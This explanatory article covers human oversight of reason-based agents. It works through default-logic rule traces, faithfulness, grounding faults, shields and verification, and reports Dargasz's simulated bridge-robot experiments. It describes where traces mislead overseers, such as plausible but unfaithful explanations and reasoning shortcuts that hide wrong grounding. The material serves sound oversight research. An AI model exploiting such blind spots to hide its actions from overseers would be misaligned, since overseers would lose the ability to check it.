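# Checking an agent's explicit reasoning against its rules while it runs

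## What a reasoning trace shows and where it can mislead

A reasoning trace is a record of the facts, rules and conclusions behind an artificial agent's decision. Some agents produce one as they work. In these agents, a component called the reasoner takes in statements about the situation ("someone is in the doorway") and applies rules to them to derive what the agent must or must not do. A trained component then carries out that duty. Researchers have built simulated delivery robots this way, and have put similar reasoners around game-playing programs and language models. An overseer, the person or body that inspects the agent and can correct it, can read the trace and compare it with the rules the agent was meant to have. How much the overseer learns depends on how well the trace matches both the actual situation and what the agent then does.

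### A courier robot and its rules

Suppose a courier robot carries parcels around an office building, and its builders have given it a rule against entering a doorway while someone is in it. This rule is a norm, which is a rule about what an agent must, must not or may do. If a woman is standing in the doorway of room 12, that fact makes the norm apply. Philosophers call such a fact a normative reason. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes normative reasons as "facts that count in favor of particular courses of action". Facts can also count against a course of action.

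Now the woman holds the door open for the robot. Waiting no longer makes sense, so the builders add a rule that the robot should go through when someone holds the door, and they rank it above the doorway rule. The doorway rule stays in place and the woman's presence still counts against entering, but the new rule overrides it. A default rule leads from a fact to a duty and holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. The robot's default rules and their order of priority make up its reason theory. Several such agents use a logic by the philosopher John Horty for their reason theories. Learning one more fact can cancel a conclusion, so a reader who sees only "someone in the doorway, therefore wait" in a trace cannot tell whether the robot considered the held door and ruled it out or never considered it.

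None of these rules turns the wheels. Agents of this kind usually get their movements from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. At each step, as Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lays out, the agent picks an action in its current state, arrives in a new state and receives a reward. It learns a policy, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. A good policy makes the expected return as large as possible, commonly with a discount on later rewards:

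return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the courier earns 1 for delivering the parcel and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.99, a delivery at step 20 is worth about 0.83, and waiting ten steps at a doorway lowers that to 0.75. This reward alone would train the robot to push through the doorway rather than wait. Adding a penalty for touching people would train it to avoid contact, but it could still squeeze past someone in a doorway. Most real settings have too many states to list, so a neural network replaces the mapping. The learned policy is then a large array of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why the robot turned left.

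### Reasons that take part and reasons composed afterwards

An overseer might see the sentence "waited because someone was in the doorway" from a robot with either of two designs. In the first, a reasoner derives the duty to wait before the robot moves and removes "enter" from the available actions, and the policy chooses among the rest. A component that blocks forbidden actions before the agent executes them is called a shield, and *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes generating one directly from an agent's reasons. In the second design, the policy acts alone, and a separate program writes the sentence afterward.

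Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents. He distinguishes policies that are readable themselves, such as a set of rules, from explanations derived after training, for instance by fitting a simpler model that imitates an opaque policy. The shielded courier is a mixture of the two, because its duties are readable but its steering is not.

The overseer wants a faithful trace, one whose stated reasons are the ones that produced the action. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations people have written. It becomes good at producing convincing explanations, but nothing ties them to how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that the claim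 that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified. For example, researchers had treated attention, the weights a language network puts on different parts of its input, as showing the network's reasoning, but later studies cast doubt on this.

The caution applies to the courier too, even though its reasoner takes part in every decision. The penalty for contact may have already taught the policy to stop for people. In that case, the reasoner derives "wait" and the shield removes "enter", but the policy would have waited anyway. The logic in the trace is correct, but the rule didn't change what the courier did. Builders can check this by logging what the policy would have done without the shield.

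### Four links between the doorway and the wheels

The robot's movement at the doorway depends on four things: the facts it recognises, the rules it holds, the conclusion it derives and the action it executes. Recognising the facts, usually called grounding, means deciding which of the reasoner's symbols are true of the present situation. If a man is standing in the doorway without holding the door, the robot should wait. If it drives in instead, any one of the four could be at fault while the other three are sound, and the record would be different in each case.

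| Faulty link | Facts in the record | Rules in the record | Conclusion in the record | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | doorway empty | complete | free to enter | enters |
| Rules | someone in doorway | doorway rule missing | free to enter | enters |
| Conclusion | someone in doorway | complete | free to enter | enters |
| Action | someone in doorway | complete | wait | enters |

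When an agent has a grounding fault, its displayed reasoning contains no error. Driving on is the right response to an empty doorway, and the reader needs a camera image or a bystander to find out that the doorway was not empty. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues call an action justified when the reasons the agent has favour it, and justifiable when the reasons that actually exist favour it. By these definitions, the courier's entry was justified but not justifiable.

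A reader can spot a missing rule only by knowing which rules should be there. The gap is easy to overlook if the display lists only the rules that fired, because a missing rule never fires. The clue is a fact that the agent recognised but drew no conclusion from. An error in the priority of two rules also stays hidden until both apply and the agent follows the one that should have lower priority.

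Errors of inference are the easiest to catch. Anyone can rerun the listed rules on the listed facts and compare results, and a short program can do it for every entry in the log. (This works because the reasoner is symbolic; when a language model writes its reasons in prose, experimenters have to test them by other means.)

If the reasoning is correct but the action is wrong, a display of the reasoning alone shows no error. The overseer can notice the fault only if the record shows the executed action beside the duty. Jahn and colleagues build this comparison into their design. When a human adviser objects to something the agent did, the reasoning module looks up what it had permitted. It can then work out whether it permitted the wrong thing or whether the acting component departed from a correct instruction and got past the guard, the component that blocks forbidden actions. This narrows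 the search for the fault but doesn't complete it, because a misread doorway, a missing rule or a faulty inference could each have led the module to permit the wrong thing.

The action fault is less clear-cut when what the robot has learned to do differs from what the people around it would call waiting. A policy trained with a penalty for contact may stop the robot with its front wheels over the sill. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, warns that an agent with sound rules can still behave unacceptably if what it learned to do does not amount to fulfilling them. Thresholds make this worse. Engineers might count the duty to wait as fulfilled whenever the estimated risk of contact is below two percent. The robot can then creep into the doorway while the log records "duty fulfilled" without mentioning the threshold.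 Dargasz proposes including any such number in the explanation or, better, in the condition of a rule, where the overseer can see it and object to it.

### Tracking: what would have happened otherwise

In the examples so far, the robot has misbehaved, which gives someone a reason to investigate. But grounding can also be wrong for months while the robot behaves correctly. Suppose every doorway in the building has a motion-sensing lamp that comes on when a person steps under it. The lit lamp and the person always appeared together in the footage that trained the robot's vision, and the network learned to respond to the lamp. Each trace correctly records that someone is in the doorway and that the doorway rule requires the robot to wait, and the robot waits. When a bulb fails, the network doesn't detect the man standing in that doorway, and the robot drives into him.

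Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss a real classifier with this defect. It sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies well, but it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It lacked tracking, a notion they adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick holds that a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. By analogy, a machine tracks a reason if changing that reason would make the machine act differently.

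Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track both the relevant facts and the relevant moral reasons of the people responsible for it, so that a change in either would change what the system does. The people whose reasons count may be designers or legislators rather than operators. Tracking does not make a system good, because the reasons it follows may be bad.

A single correct-looking trace cannot establish tracking, because tracking is defined by what would happen under other conditions. The trace records one doorway on one occasion, with the lamp lit and a person present, and doesn't show what would happen if only one of them were there. A thousand more traces from the same building add very little if the lamp is lit exactly when someone is present. To test for tracking, the overseer has to change one without the other and watch what the agent does.

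The simplest test is to change a fact. For example, someone can light the lamp over an empty doorway or put a dummy under an unlit lamp. If the trace doesn't reflect the change, the grounding is at fault. If the trace does reflect it but the wheels don't respond, the fault is in a later step.

The overseer can also change a rule, for example delete the doorway rule and run the robot against the dummy again. If the robot still waits, something else is causing it to wait, probably the contact penalty, and the overseer knows that editing this rule may not change the behaviour.

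A rule change can also expose bad grounding. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a car whose rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Its training checks only whether it stops correctly, so a network that reports "red light" when it sees a pedestrian makes no driving errors, but its explanation cites a red light that isn't there. The rules then change to let the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. In an emergency, the car meets a pedestrian, reports a red light and no pedestrian, and drives on. Marconato and colleagues call this fault a reasoning shortcut, and point out that accuracy in training, and possibly in testing, will not reveal it. Telling the network which images contain pedestrians would help, but such labels are usually unavailable.

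Research on explaining language models makes much the same demand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to refute the explanation it examines, and notes that some explanation methods give the same output after researchers randomize the model's weights. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. That seems too strong for the courier's rules and inferences, which a person can follow and recompute, but it holds for the courier's vision and steering.

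*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can't observe an opaque decision process directly, so they measure faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. One failed test can disprove faithfulness, but proving it would take a very large number of cases or all of them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to speak of degrees of faithfulness, and of faithfulness for particular kinds of input. If a courier passes the lamp test at ten wooden doors, that is some evidence that its reasoning is faithful at wooden doors, but glass doors would need a separate test.

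### Watching live, reading logs, proving in advance

An overseer can watch the trace while the robot works, read it afterwards, or try to prove something about the robot before it is deployed. Someone watching live can see the doorway as well as the screen, so they can notice if the robot misreads the doorway and may have time to stop it. But it is hard to keep watching closely. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, cite research in which people supervising automated systems lose focus and start to see anomalies as normal. They add that continually intervening in an agent's individual actions defeats the purpose of having an autonomous agent.

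A later audit cannot undo a collision, but it gives the auditor time to read slowly and compare entries across weeks. This can reveal patterns that no single entry shows. For example, each wait at a busy doorway may be correct, yet one wing of the building gets all its parcels late. With a simulator, the auditor can also replay a scene under an altered rule. The auditor can only check what the builders chose to record. Without stored images, the auditor cannot check the trace's grounding in what the agent saw, and without a record of the executed action alongside the duty, the auditor cannot tell when the policy failed to follow that duty.

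Advance verification is the only one of these methods that covers situations nobody has encountered. The builders state a property, such as "whenever someone is in the doorway, the robot does not enter", and prove that it always holds. A separate reasoner and shield make this much easier, because the shield removes "enter" whatever the neural policy proposes, so the proof doesn't need to cover the policy's internals. The proof must still show that each permitted movement keeps the robot out of the doorway, and Jahn and colleagues expect that in some environments such a check will be "probabilistic at best". Changing the rules or the shield also requires a new proof.

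Grounding remains the weak point because the proof is about the symbol "someone in the doorway", which is true whenever the vision network reports it. Marconato and colleagues warn that wrong grounding undermines verification for this reason. The courier that learned to respond to lamps would satisfy the property in every case, including on the night the bulb failed.

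## A delivery robot whose reasons are drawn as a graph

Dargasz built a working agent of this kind in simulation, with a display that draws its reasoning as a graph while it moves. The agent is a robot that has to carry a package over a bridge. People also cross the bridge, and sometimes a person falls into the river and will drown unless the robot pulls them out. Baum and colleagues had described the design the year before, using the same bridge example, and left the testing to later work.

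### The bridge, the facts and the duties

The main version of the simulation is a seven-by-seven grid, with land to the north and south and water in between, crossed by a single bridge. At each step the robot can move in one of four directions, pull someone out of the water or stay where it is. One person walks across the bridge. Another walks along the southern shore to a dangerous tile, always falls in there, and drowns after 15 steps in the water. If the robot steps onto a bridge tile where someone is standing, it always pushes that person into the water. The robot cannot see how much time a drowning person has left.

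The robot reasons about two facts: B, that someone is on the bridge, and D, that someone is drowning. It gets the truth of each directly from the simulation, so it cannot misread the scene the way the courier with the lamps did. A physical robot would have to work out B and D from its sensors.

Two duties can follow from these facts. C is the duty not to push anyone off the bridge, and R is the duty to rescue a person from the water as quickly as possible. Dargasz treats C as a constraint, because the robot can usually respect it while delivering, and R as a goal, because the robot has to stop delivering to pursue it.

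The robot uses three neural networks to carry out its duties and the delivery task. A delivery network chooses steps towards the destination, and a rescue network chooses steps towards people in the water. A bridge-guarding network estimates each possible action's risk of pushing someone off the bridge.

### Horty's default logic

The reasoner adds a set W of facts to the robot's reason theory, and the two together form a default theory. After training, the robot has two rules and one priority:

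- δ₁: B → C (if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off)
- δ₂: D → R (if someone is drowning, rescue them)
- δ₁ < δ₂ (the rescue rule outranks the rule against pushing)

A stronger rule overrides a weaker one, as the held-door rule did for the courier. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty gives the example of Tweety, a penguin. The default that penguins don't fly outranks the default that birds do, so we conclude that Tweety can't fly.

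To get this result formally, Horty considers every subset of the rules. He calls such a subset a scenario, and it represents the rules that a reasoner might accept. Given a scenario S, each rule in the theory can have the following properties:

- It is triggered if its premise follows from W together with the conclusions of the rules in S.
- It is conflicted if the opposite of its conclusion follows from W together with the conclusions of the rules in S.
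- It is defeated if some triggered rule has higher priority and the conclusion of that stronger rule, together with W, implies the opposite of its own conclusion.
- It is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it, so a reasoner who accepts those rules and then works out which rules are binding ends up with the same set.

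Horty notes that this definition needs refining for some theories. A rule from A to A would pass the test by supporting itself, and some sets of rules have no proper scenario at all. Neither problem arises for the robot, because its rules lead from facts to duties and no duty is the premise of another rule.

### Three states worked out by hand

With two rules there are four scenarios: the empty set ∅, {δ₁}, {δ₂} and {δ₁, δ₂}.

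Suppose first that someone is on the bridge and nobody is in the water, so W = {B}. B triggers rule δ₁ in all four scenarios because it is one of the facts. Rule δ₂ is never triggered, because nothing implies D. Nothing contradicts C, so the binding rules are {δ₁} whichever scenario the reasoner starts from. Only {δ₁} matches its own binding rules, so it is the only proper scenario, and the robot's duty is C.

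If someone is drowning and the bridge is empty, W = {D}. Repeating the same steps with the rules swapped gives {δ₂} as the only proper scenario, so the duty is R.

Now suppose someone is drowning and another person stands on the bridge in the robot's way. The robot would push that person off if it took the quickest route to the rescue, so it cannot fulfil both duties. The reasoner adds this conflict to the facts, which gives W = {B, D, ¬(C ∧ R)}, where the last item means "not both C and R".

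| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | δ₁, δ₂ | none | δ₁ | δ₂ | no |
| {δ₁} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₂ | δ₁ | none | no |
| {δ₂} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | δ₁ | δ₂ | yes |
| {δ₁, δ₂} | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁ | none | no |

Rule δ₁ is defeated in every row, because δ₂ is triggered, ranks higher and rules out C once the reasoner knows it cannot have both. In the last row, accepting both rules contradicts W. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the opposite of each duty, so both rules are conflicted. That leaves {δ₂} as the only proper scenario, so the robot should go to the rescue.

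Baum and colleagues and Dargasz changed one detail of the logic to get this result. Horty's definition requires the stronger rule's conclusion to contradict the weaker rule's conclusion by itself. Rescuing one person and not pushing another conflict only when someone is in the way, so the robot's version also uses W to check for a contradiction. Without that change, {δ₁} would pass the test too, and the priority would have no effect.

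If B and D are both true but the duties don't clash, for example because the person on the bridge is not in the robot's path, both rules bind and the proper scenario is {δ₁, δ₂}.

A robot that has not yet learned the priority has two proper scenarios in the dilemma, {δ₁} and {δ₂}. Horty's example of such a tie is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. By default, Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. If the Quaker rule had priority, the only conclusion would be that Nixon was a pacifist, as a review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. Without a priority, a cautious reasoner could accept only what every proper scenario supports, but then the robot would have neither C nor R as a duty. Horty also mentions picking one scenario arbitrarily, which he calls sensible. Dargasz's robot does this so that it can still act when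 there is a tie.

The robot uses only the simplest part of Horty's theory. In fuller versions, a reasoner can derive the priorities from further rules, so that they depend on the circumstances. It can also set a rule aside. For example, someone who learns that they have taken a drug that makes everything look red no longer has a reason to believe that a red-looking object is red. The robot's priority is fixed, so it ranks the rescue first whether a drowning person has two steps left or fourteen.

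### From rules to actions

The robot starts without any rules or priorities. Dargasz's algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Read the current state and which of the facts are true.
2. Check whether any single next action is compatible with all the duties that the triggered rules support. If none is, add to W that the robot cannot fulfil those duties together.
3. Compute the proper scenarios.
4. If there are several, pick one at random.
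5. If the chosen scenario contains a goal such as R, carry out the action selected by the network for that goal.
6. If it contains no goal, block any actions that its constraints forbid and let the delivery network choose among the rest.
7. If the moral judge objects to the action, update the rules and priorities.

The second step relies on the trained networks. Only the action that the rescue network selects counts as fulfilling R, while any action that the bridge-guarding network classifies as safe counts as fulfilling C. If the rescue network's action is not among the safe ones, the reasoner records a conflict, ¬(C ∧ R). An overseer can recompute everything that follows from ¬(C ∧ R), but needs the two networks' outputs to check ¬(C ∧ R) itself.

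The moral judge is whoever has the authority to correct the robot. Dargasz imagines a person or group in this role, but her experiments used a program with fixed rules. The judge receives the state, the facts and the action. If the action violated a duty, the judge returns that duty and the fact that was the reason for it.

Suppose a new robot continues its delivery while someone is drowning. The judge returns R and D, and the robot adds the rule D → R (δ₂). It learns B → C (δ₁) in the same way after it pushes someone. When it later faces the dilemma, it has both rules but no priority between them, so it picks {δ₁} at random and holds back from the bridge. The judge again returns R and D, but the robot already has that rule, so it ranks the rule above every rule in the scenario it chose, which gives δ₁ < δ₂. If it had picked {δ₂}, the judge would have had no reason to object to the rescue.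 The robot would have learned nothing about the priority and would choose at random again the next time the two duties conflicted.

The algorithm can add priorities but cannot remove them. This matters if the judge is inconsistent, a possibility that Baum and colleagues leave for future research. Suppose one person teaches the robot to put the rescue first and another later teaches it the reverse. Each rule then outranks the other, so in the dilemma both are defeated and the only proper scenario is the empty one. Under the algorithm as written, the robot would have no duty and would continue its delivery as if nobody were there.

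### Whether the ban on pushing filters a rescue

When C is the only duty, a shield limits the delivery network's actions. The network ranks its actions by preference, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked one that is not too risky. But when the chosen scenario contains R, the algorithm uses the rescue network without computing a shield. This could look like a gap, because C may also be binding at that moment.

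Dargasz proves that it makes no difference to the action. Suppose that C and R were both in the proper scenario and the rescue network selected an unsafe action. No action would then satisfy both duties, so the reasoner would already have added ¬(C ∧ R) to W. Both rules would be conflicted, and the scenario would not be proper. So whenever both duties bind, the shield would have allowed the rescue action. This result depends on the accuracy of the bridge-guarding network, because "safe" here means that this network estimates a low risk.

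The design has a drawback when the duties clash. Suppose the rescue network ranks moving down, into a person on the bridge, slightly above moving left, towards a second bridge that is free. Only "down" counts as fulfilling R, so the reasoner finds a conflict and the priority sends the robot into the person. The reasoner doesn't check the rescue network's second-ranked move. Baum and colleagues had planned a single shield for all duties, and in their version an action fulfils R if it begins any course of action that achieves the rescue. "Left" could then satisfy both duties, and the shield would allow it.

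### Training

Dargasz trained the three networks one after another. The rescue and delivery networks each trained for 3,000 episodes using deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The rescue network received a reward when nobody was left in the water, and the delivery network received one for reaching the destination.

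Dargasz trained the bridge-guarding network on 30,000 random positions, each lasting a single step. She trained it as an adversary, so it learned to find the action most likely to push someone off the bridge. The shield blocks an action if the network's estimate for it exceeds 0.8. This set-up assumes that each state has at most one dangerous action, which is true of the layouts she used. It also looks only one step ahead, so the robot may walk right up to a person as long as it doesn't step onto their tile.

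Once the networks were finished, the robot learned the two rules and the priority in 100 episodes with the judge. Dargasz wrote judges that teach different priorities, but the one she used in the experiments always put the rescue first.

### What the display shows

One of the display's two parts is a map of the current state. It shows the destination in green, the robot as a white circle, and people as black circles on land and red circles in the water. The top left corner lists the facts that are true in that state.

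The other part is a graph of the robot's reason theory. It has a node for each fact and each duty, and a line for each rule the robot has learned. Red circles mark the facts that are true now and the duties the robot currently treats as binding, and blue circles mark the rest. The order of priority appears as text. The robot stores its rules and priorities as a graph of the same form, so an overseer sees the rules the reasoner uses, not an explanation composed afterwards.

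Dargasz placed the robot in three states and compared the graph with what the robot did.

| State | Red | Blue | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot next to a person on the bridge | B, C | D, R | waited until the person moved, then went on |
| Person in the water | D, R | B, C | moved to the person and pulled them out |
| Both, with the duties in conflict | B, D, R | C | went to the rescue |

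The graph matched the hand derivations each time, and the robot's behaviour fitted the graph. The waiting on the bridge is particularly good evidence that the rule made a difference, because the delivery network had selected a move down and the shield blocked it. A penalty in training might also make a robot stop for people, but Dargasz's delivery network had no such penalty. It also finished training before the bridge-guarding network existed, so it couldn't have learned to wait from the shield.

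The dilemma is a weaker test of the priority because the rescue network never learned to avoid pushing people, so it would head for the drowning person whenever it had control. A robot with the opposite priority should wait in the same state, but Dargasz does not report that comparison.

A red fact connected to a blue duty, like B and C in the dilemma, means that the robot noticed a reason and did not act on it. The graph has no node for the conflict, so the overseer has to infer why. The overseer needs the text with the priorities for this, because a robot that has no priority and picks the rescue at random produces the same red and blue circles as one that has learned to put the rescue first.

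The display also omits the networks' values for the different actions, as well as the risk estimates and the threshold of 0.8 that decide what counts as pushing. Dargasz lists risk estimates for some states in an appendix. In one, where the robot stands directly above a person on the bridge, the network's estimated risk is about 0.998 for moving down and below 0.02 for every other action. The exact threshold hardly matters in such a case, but someone watching the graph couldn't know that. The graph doesn't record the robot's action either, so the overseer also has to watch the map and decide whether the robot's movement fulfills the duty.

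Dargasz argues that seeing the reasoning lets people base their trust in the robot on what it can and cannot do. That is reasonable for its rules and priorities, which take a few seconds to read when there are only two rules. But the graph doesn't show the workings of the networks as clearly. Dargasz also acknowledges that more complex reasoning will need better tools to keep it readable.

### A thousand episodes

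Dargasz then ran the trained robot for 1,000 episodes in the same simulation, and it delivered the package in all of them. Someone ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the robot earned a rescue reward for each. The robot often delivered the package before the person on the shore reached the dangerous tile, which helps explain why nobody needed rescuing in the other episodes. It detected a conflict between its duties 44 times and pushed someone off the bridge 44 times.

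The risk estimates are needed to show that the pushes happened in the conflicts, because equal totals alone would not prove it. Dargasz found that the actions above the threshold were exactly those in which the robot steps onto an occupied bridge tile. The shield would have blocked each of these if the robot had only been delivering its package, so the robot can only have pushed people during a rescue that overrode C, as its reason theory required.

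Whether the agent with the reasoner should have pushed anyone is a separate question. For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent without a reasoner, using a single reward that combined delivery, rescues and a penalty for pushing. In its own 1,000 episodes, this agent made every delivery, rescued someone in all 874 episodes in which a person was in the water, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait a step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where the person on the shore always fell in, and went there beforehand to wait.

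Dargasz regards this as overfitting, since nobody outside the simulation would know the time or place of a drowning in advance. She defends the robot's priority by arguing that the judge didn't know them either. This is a fair objection to the comparison agent's waiting at the right spot, but a less convincing defence of pushing someone to save a single step, because a human rescuer who didn't know the exact time would often still pause for a moment.

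In further tests, the robot's reasoning responded little to the odds. Dargasz made drowning and pushing depend on chance and started 1,000 episodes in the dilemma. With a 10 percent chance of drowning at each step, the robot pushed someone in 456 episodes and completed 761 rescues. When she raised the chance to 30 percent, it still pushed someone in 450 episodes but completed only 413 rescues. The facts, rules and priority were the same in both tests, so an overseer would have seen the same graph at the start of every episode.

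An overseer who objects to the pushing can at least see which part of the reasoning to change. Reversing the priority would make the robot wait for the bridge to clear even if the person drowned in the meantime. Dargasz suggests adding a third rule, a duty to pull the person out before they drown. It would rank above the ban on pushing, and the existing duty to rescue as quickly as possible would rank below the ban. If there was time to wait, the new duty would not conflict with C, so the robot would hold back. Otherwise it would push. But to apply the new rule, the robot would need to estimate how long the person can stay afloat.

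## How the delivery robot's behaviour departed from its reasoning

So far the graph has been right about the robot's duties, and the robot has done what the graph showed. In some of the thesis's other tests, the networks carried out a duty in a way the judge would not accept, or failed to carry it out at all. In others, the robot followed its rules exactly, but the rules left out something that most people would think mattered. An overseer needs to tell these failures apart to know whether to retrain a network or rewrite a rule.

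### What each duty means in practice

The judge in Dargasz's experiments is a program. One part of it, which she calls the translator, defines which movements fulfil each duty. Under C, the ban on pushing, the robot must stay off a bridge while someone else is on it, and stop moving if it is already there. Under R, the duty to rescue, it must take the shortest path to the person in the water, starting with whoever fell in first if there are several. A human judge could plausibly read the duties the same way.

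The networks learned from rewards that Dargasz wrote separately and never received these definitions. The bridge-guarding network's training signal depended only on whether the robot stepped onto a bridge tile where a person was standing and the person ended up in the water. Walking onto the bridge two tiles behind someone doesn't cause that, so the network rates it as safe.

The rescue network received its reward when nobody was left in the water. The discount makes later rewards worth less, so the network learned to clear the water in as few steps as possible, regardless of who had fallen in first. Suppose the first person to fall in is five steps to the east, the second is two steps to the west, and each pull takes one step. Clearing the water takes 11 steps if the robot goes west first and 14 if it goes east first. With the discount of 0.9 that Dargasz used, a reward of 1 is worth about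 0.35 after the first route and 0.25 after the second, so the network goes to the nearer person. If the robot has just pushed someone in during a rescue, it pulls that person out before going on to the one it set out to save.

The order of rescue can affect who survives. In the main simulation, people drown after 15 steps in the water. If the person to the east has been in the water for six steps and the other has just fallen in, the robot can save both by following the judge's order. If it goes to the nearest person first, it reaches the eastern swimmer two steps too late. The robot's graph doesn't distinguish one swimmer from another.

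The judge can do little about either mismatch. Suppose the robot follows a person across the bridge at a safe distance. Its graph correctly shows B and C in red. The judge detects the robot moving on an occupied bridge and returns C with the reason B, in effect teaching the robot a rule it already has and is already applying. The judge cannot tell the robot that it has the right duty but is not fulfilling it, because feedback consists only of a duty and a reason and goes only to the reasoner. Taken literally, the published algorithm would respond by ranking the rule above itself. In the working program, the robot ignores feedback about a duty it has already recognised. This protects the reason theory, but the robot will keep following people across the bridge however often the judge sends this feedback.

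The objections could still help someone reading a log. If the judge keeps returning a duty that is already red, the complaint is probably about how the robot carries it out. Dargasz suggests that a more specific duty could specify which swimmer the robot should rescue first. Similarly, a duty to stay off the bridge while it is occupied could work. But a network would have to learn what the new duty requires, and its reward would need to match the duty's wording.

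### The blocked bridge

In another test, the map has two bridges, and a person always stands on the one on the shortest route. Dargasz first trained the delivery network without the shield, so it learned to go straight through the person. She then switched the shield on and ran 1,000 episodes. The robot pushed nobody, but it made no deliveries because it kept trying to cross the occupied bridge and the shield blocked it each time.

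The robot was obeying C, and the graph would have correctly shown this. But the graph would also have looked just like that of the successful wait described earlier, in which the person moved on and the robot crossed. An overseer would have to watch the map for a while to realise that this wait would never end.

Dargasz then trained the delivery network with the shield in place. The network learned to use the other bridge, and the robot made 1,000 deliveries in 1,000 episodes, again without pushing anyone. She concludes that delivery and moral reasoning can't be completely separate when a duty is a ban, because the delivery network has to learn routes that the ban allows.

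Experiments elsewhere offer qualified support for training with a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents in a small grid world where they can slip into lava. Those trained with a shield earned high rewards early and committed few safety violations. An agent trained without one reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training. However, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a snake game in which all the agents were tested without a shield, and the one that had trained without a shield did best. It outperformed even agents that had received a penalty of 100 for each blocked action. Training with a shield seems to prepare a policy only for acting with that shield.

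The delivery robot had a similar weakness. Dargasz took the robot that had learned to use the free bridge and moved the person onto that bridge. The bridge-guarding network's training had never included anyone standing there, and it failed to rate the crossing as dangerous. The robot made all 1,000 deliveries, pushed someone 438 times and never detected a conflict between its duties. This time it did break its rule. The simulation supplies the facts directly, so the graph would presumably still have shown that someone was on a bridge and that the robot must not push them.

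Retraining only the bridge-guarding network stopped the pushes, but deliveries fell to 586 because the delivery network still sent the robot to the bridge, which was now closed to it. The robot made all its deliveries again only after Dargasz retrained both networks.

People had been falling into the water at a tile on the shore. When she moved that tile to a bridge, rescues failed in much the same way, and the robot kept going to the old spot. Someone was in the water in 396 of the 1,000 episodes, and the robot earned only 99 rescue rewards. An overseer would have seen D and R in red and a robot moving purposefully in the wrong direction.

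### The same graph at different odds

In the tests with added randomness, by contrast, the robot did what its rules required throughout. Every episode began in the dilemma. A collision on the bridge had a 50 percent chance of pushing the person off, and the swimmer had a fixed chance of drowning at each step.

| Chance of drowning at each step | Episodes with a conflict | Pushes | Rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
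| 0.10 | 1,000 | 456 | 761 |
| 0.11 | 1,000 | 458 | 719 |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 450 | 413 |

(The thesis's appendix lists a larger map for these tests than the main text implies, so the figures are best compared with one another and not with the earlier results.)

The pushes stay close to half because the robot always takes the same route and chance decides the rest. The rescues fall because more swimmers drown before the robot arrives. The graph started the same at all three odds.

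This reasoning leaves out how likely the swimmer is to drown during the wait. Each step of waiting exposes the swimmer to one more chance of drowning. If one step is enough to clear the bridge and nothing else changes, a rough calculation suggests that waiting would reduce the rescues from 761 to about 685 when that chance is 0.1, and from 413 to about 290 when it is 0.3. In both cases, about 450 people would be spared a fall into dangerous water. A judge might decide to hurry in both cases, to wait in both, or to wait only when the swimmer is likely to last. Retraining the networks can't teach the robot the last of these policies, because its priority is fixed and its only facts are B and D.

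Dargasz sees some advantage in the fixed priority. She calls an agent morally robust if morally significant changes in its behaviour are proportional to morally significant changes in the circumstances. An agent guided by rewards might switch from waiting to pushing when the chance of drowning rises from 0.10 to 0.11, a threshold nobody deliberately chose, whereas her robot would not. But proportionality should also mean that behaviour changes when circumstances change significantly, and the robot's decision stayed the same when the chance of drowning tripled. Dargasz acknowledges this limitation and compares it to the objection that strict duty-based ethics can lead to catastrophe.

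One of Dargasz's proposed repairs uses the fuller version of Horty's logic, in which some rules set the priority of others. A new rule would rank the ban on pushing above the rescue if the robot had a safe action that kept the expected rescue reward above a threshold. Another would reverse the order if it had no such action. The graph could then differ for drowning chances of 0.1 and 0.3. Dargasz argues that the threshold is a moral choice that programmers shouldn't set arbitrarily, and she would like the robot to learn it from the judge's feedback. But the expected reward would have to come from a trained network, so the overseer would have another learned estimate to check.

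### Better results without any reasons

The agent that Dargasz trained for comparison, which rescued someone in all 874 cases and pushed nobody, learned from a single sum:

reward = delivery + w × (rescue − push)

Each term is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. The weight w comes from a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues for finding the smallest weight that makes every optimal policy morally optimal too. The method gave 0.53 when every episode began in the same state, and 3.56 when applied to all states. The higher value was for a state in which the agent is about to deliver its package and has to turn back for a drowning person. Dargasz trained the agent with a weight of 3.45.

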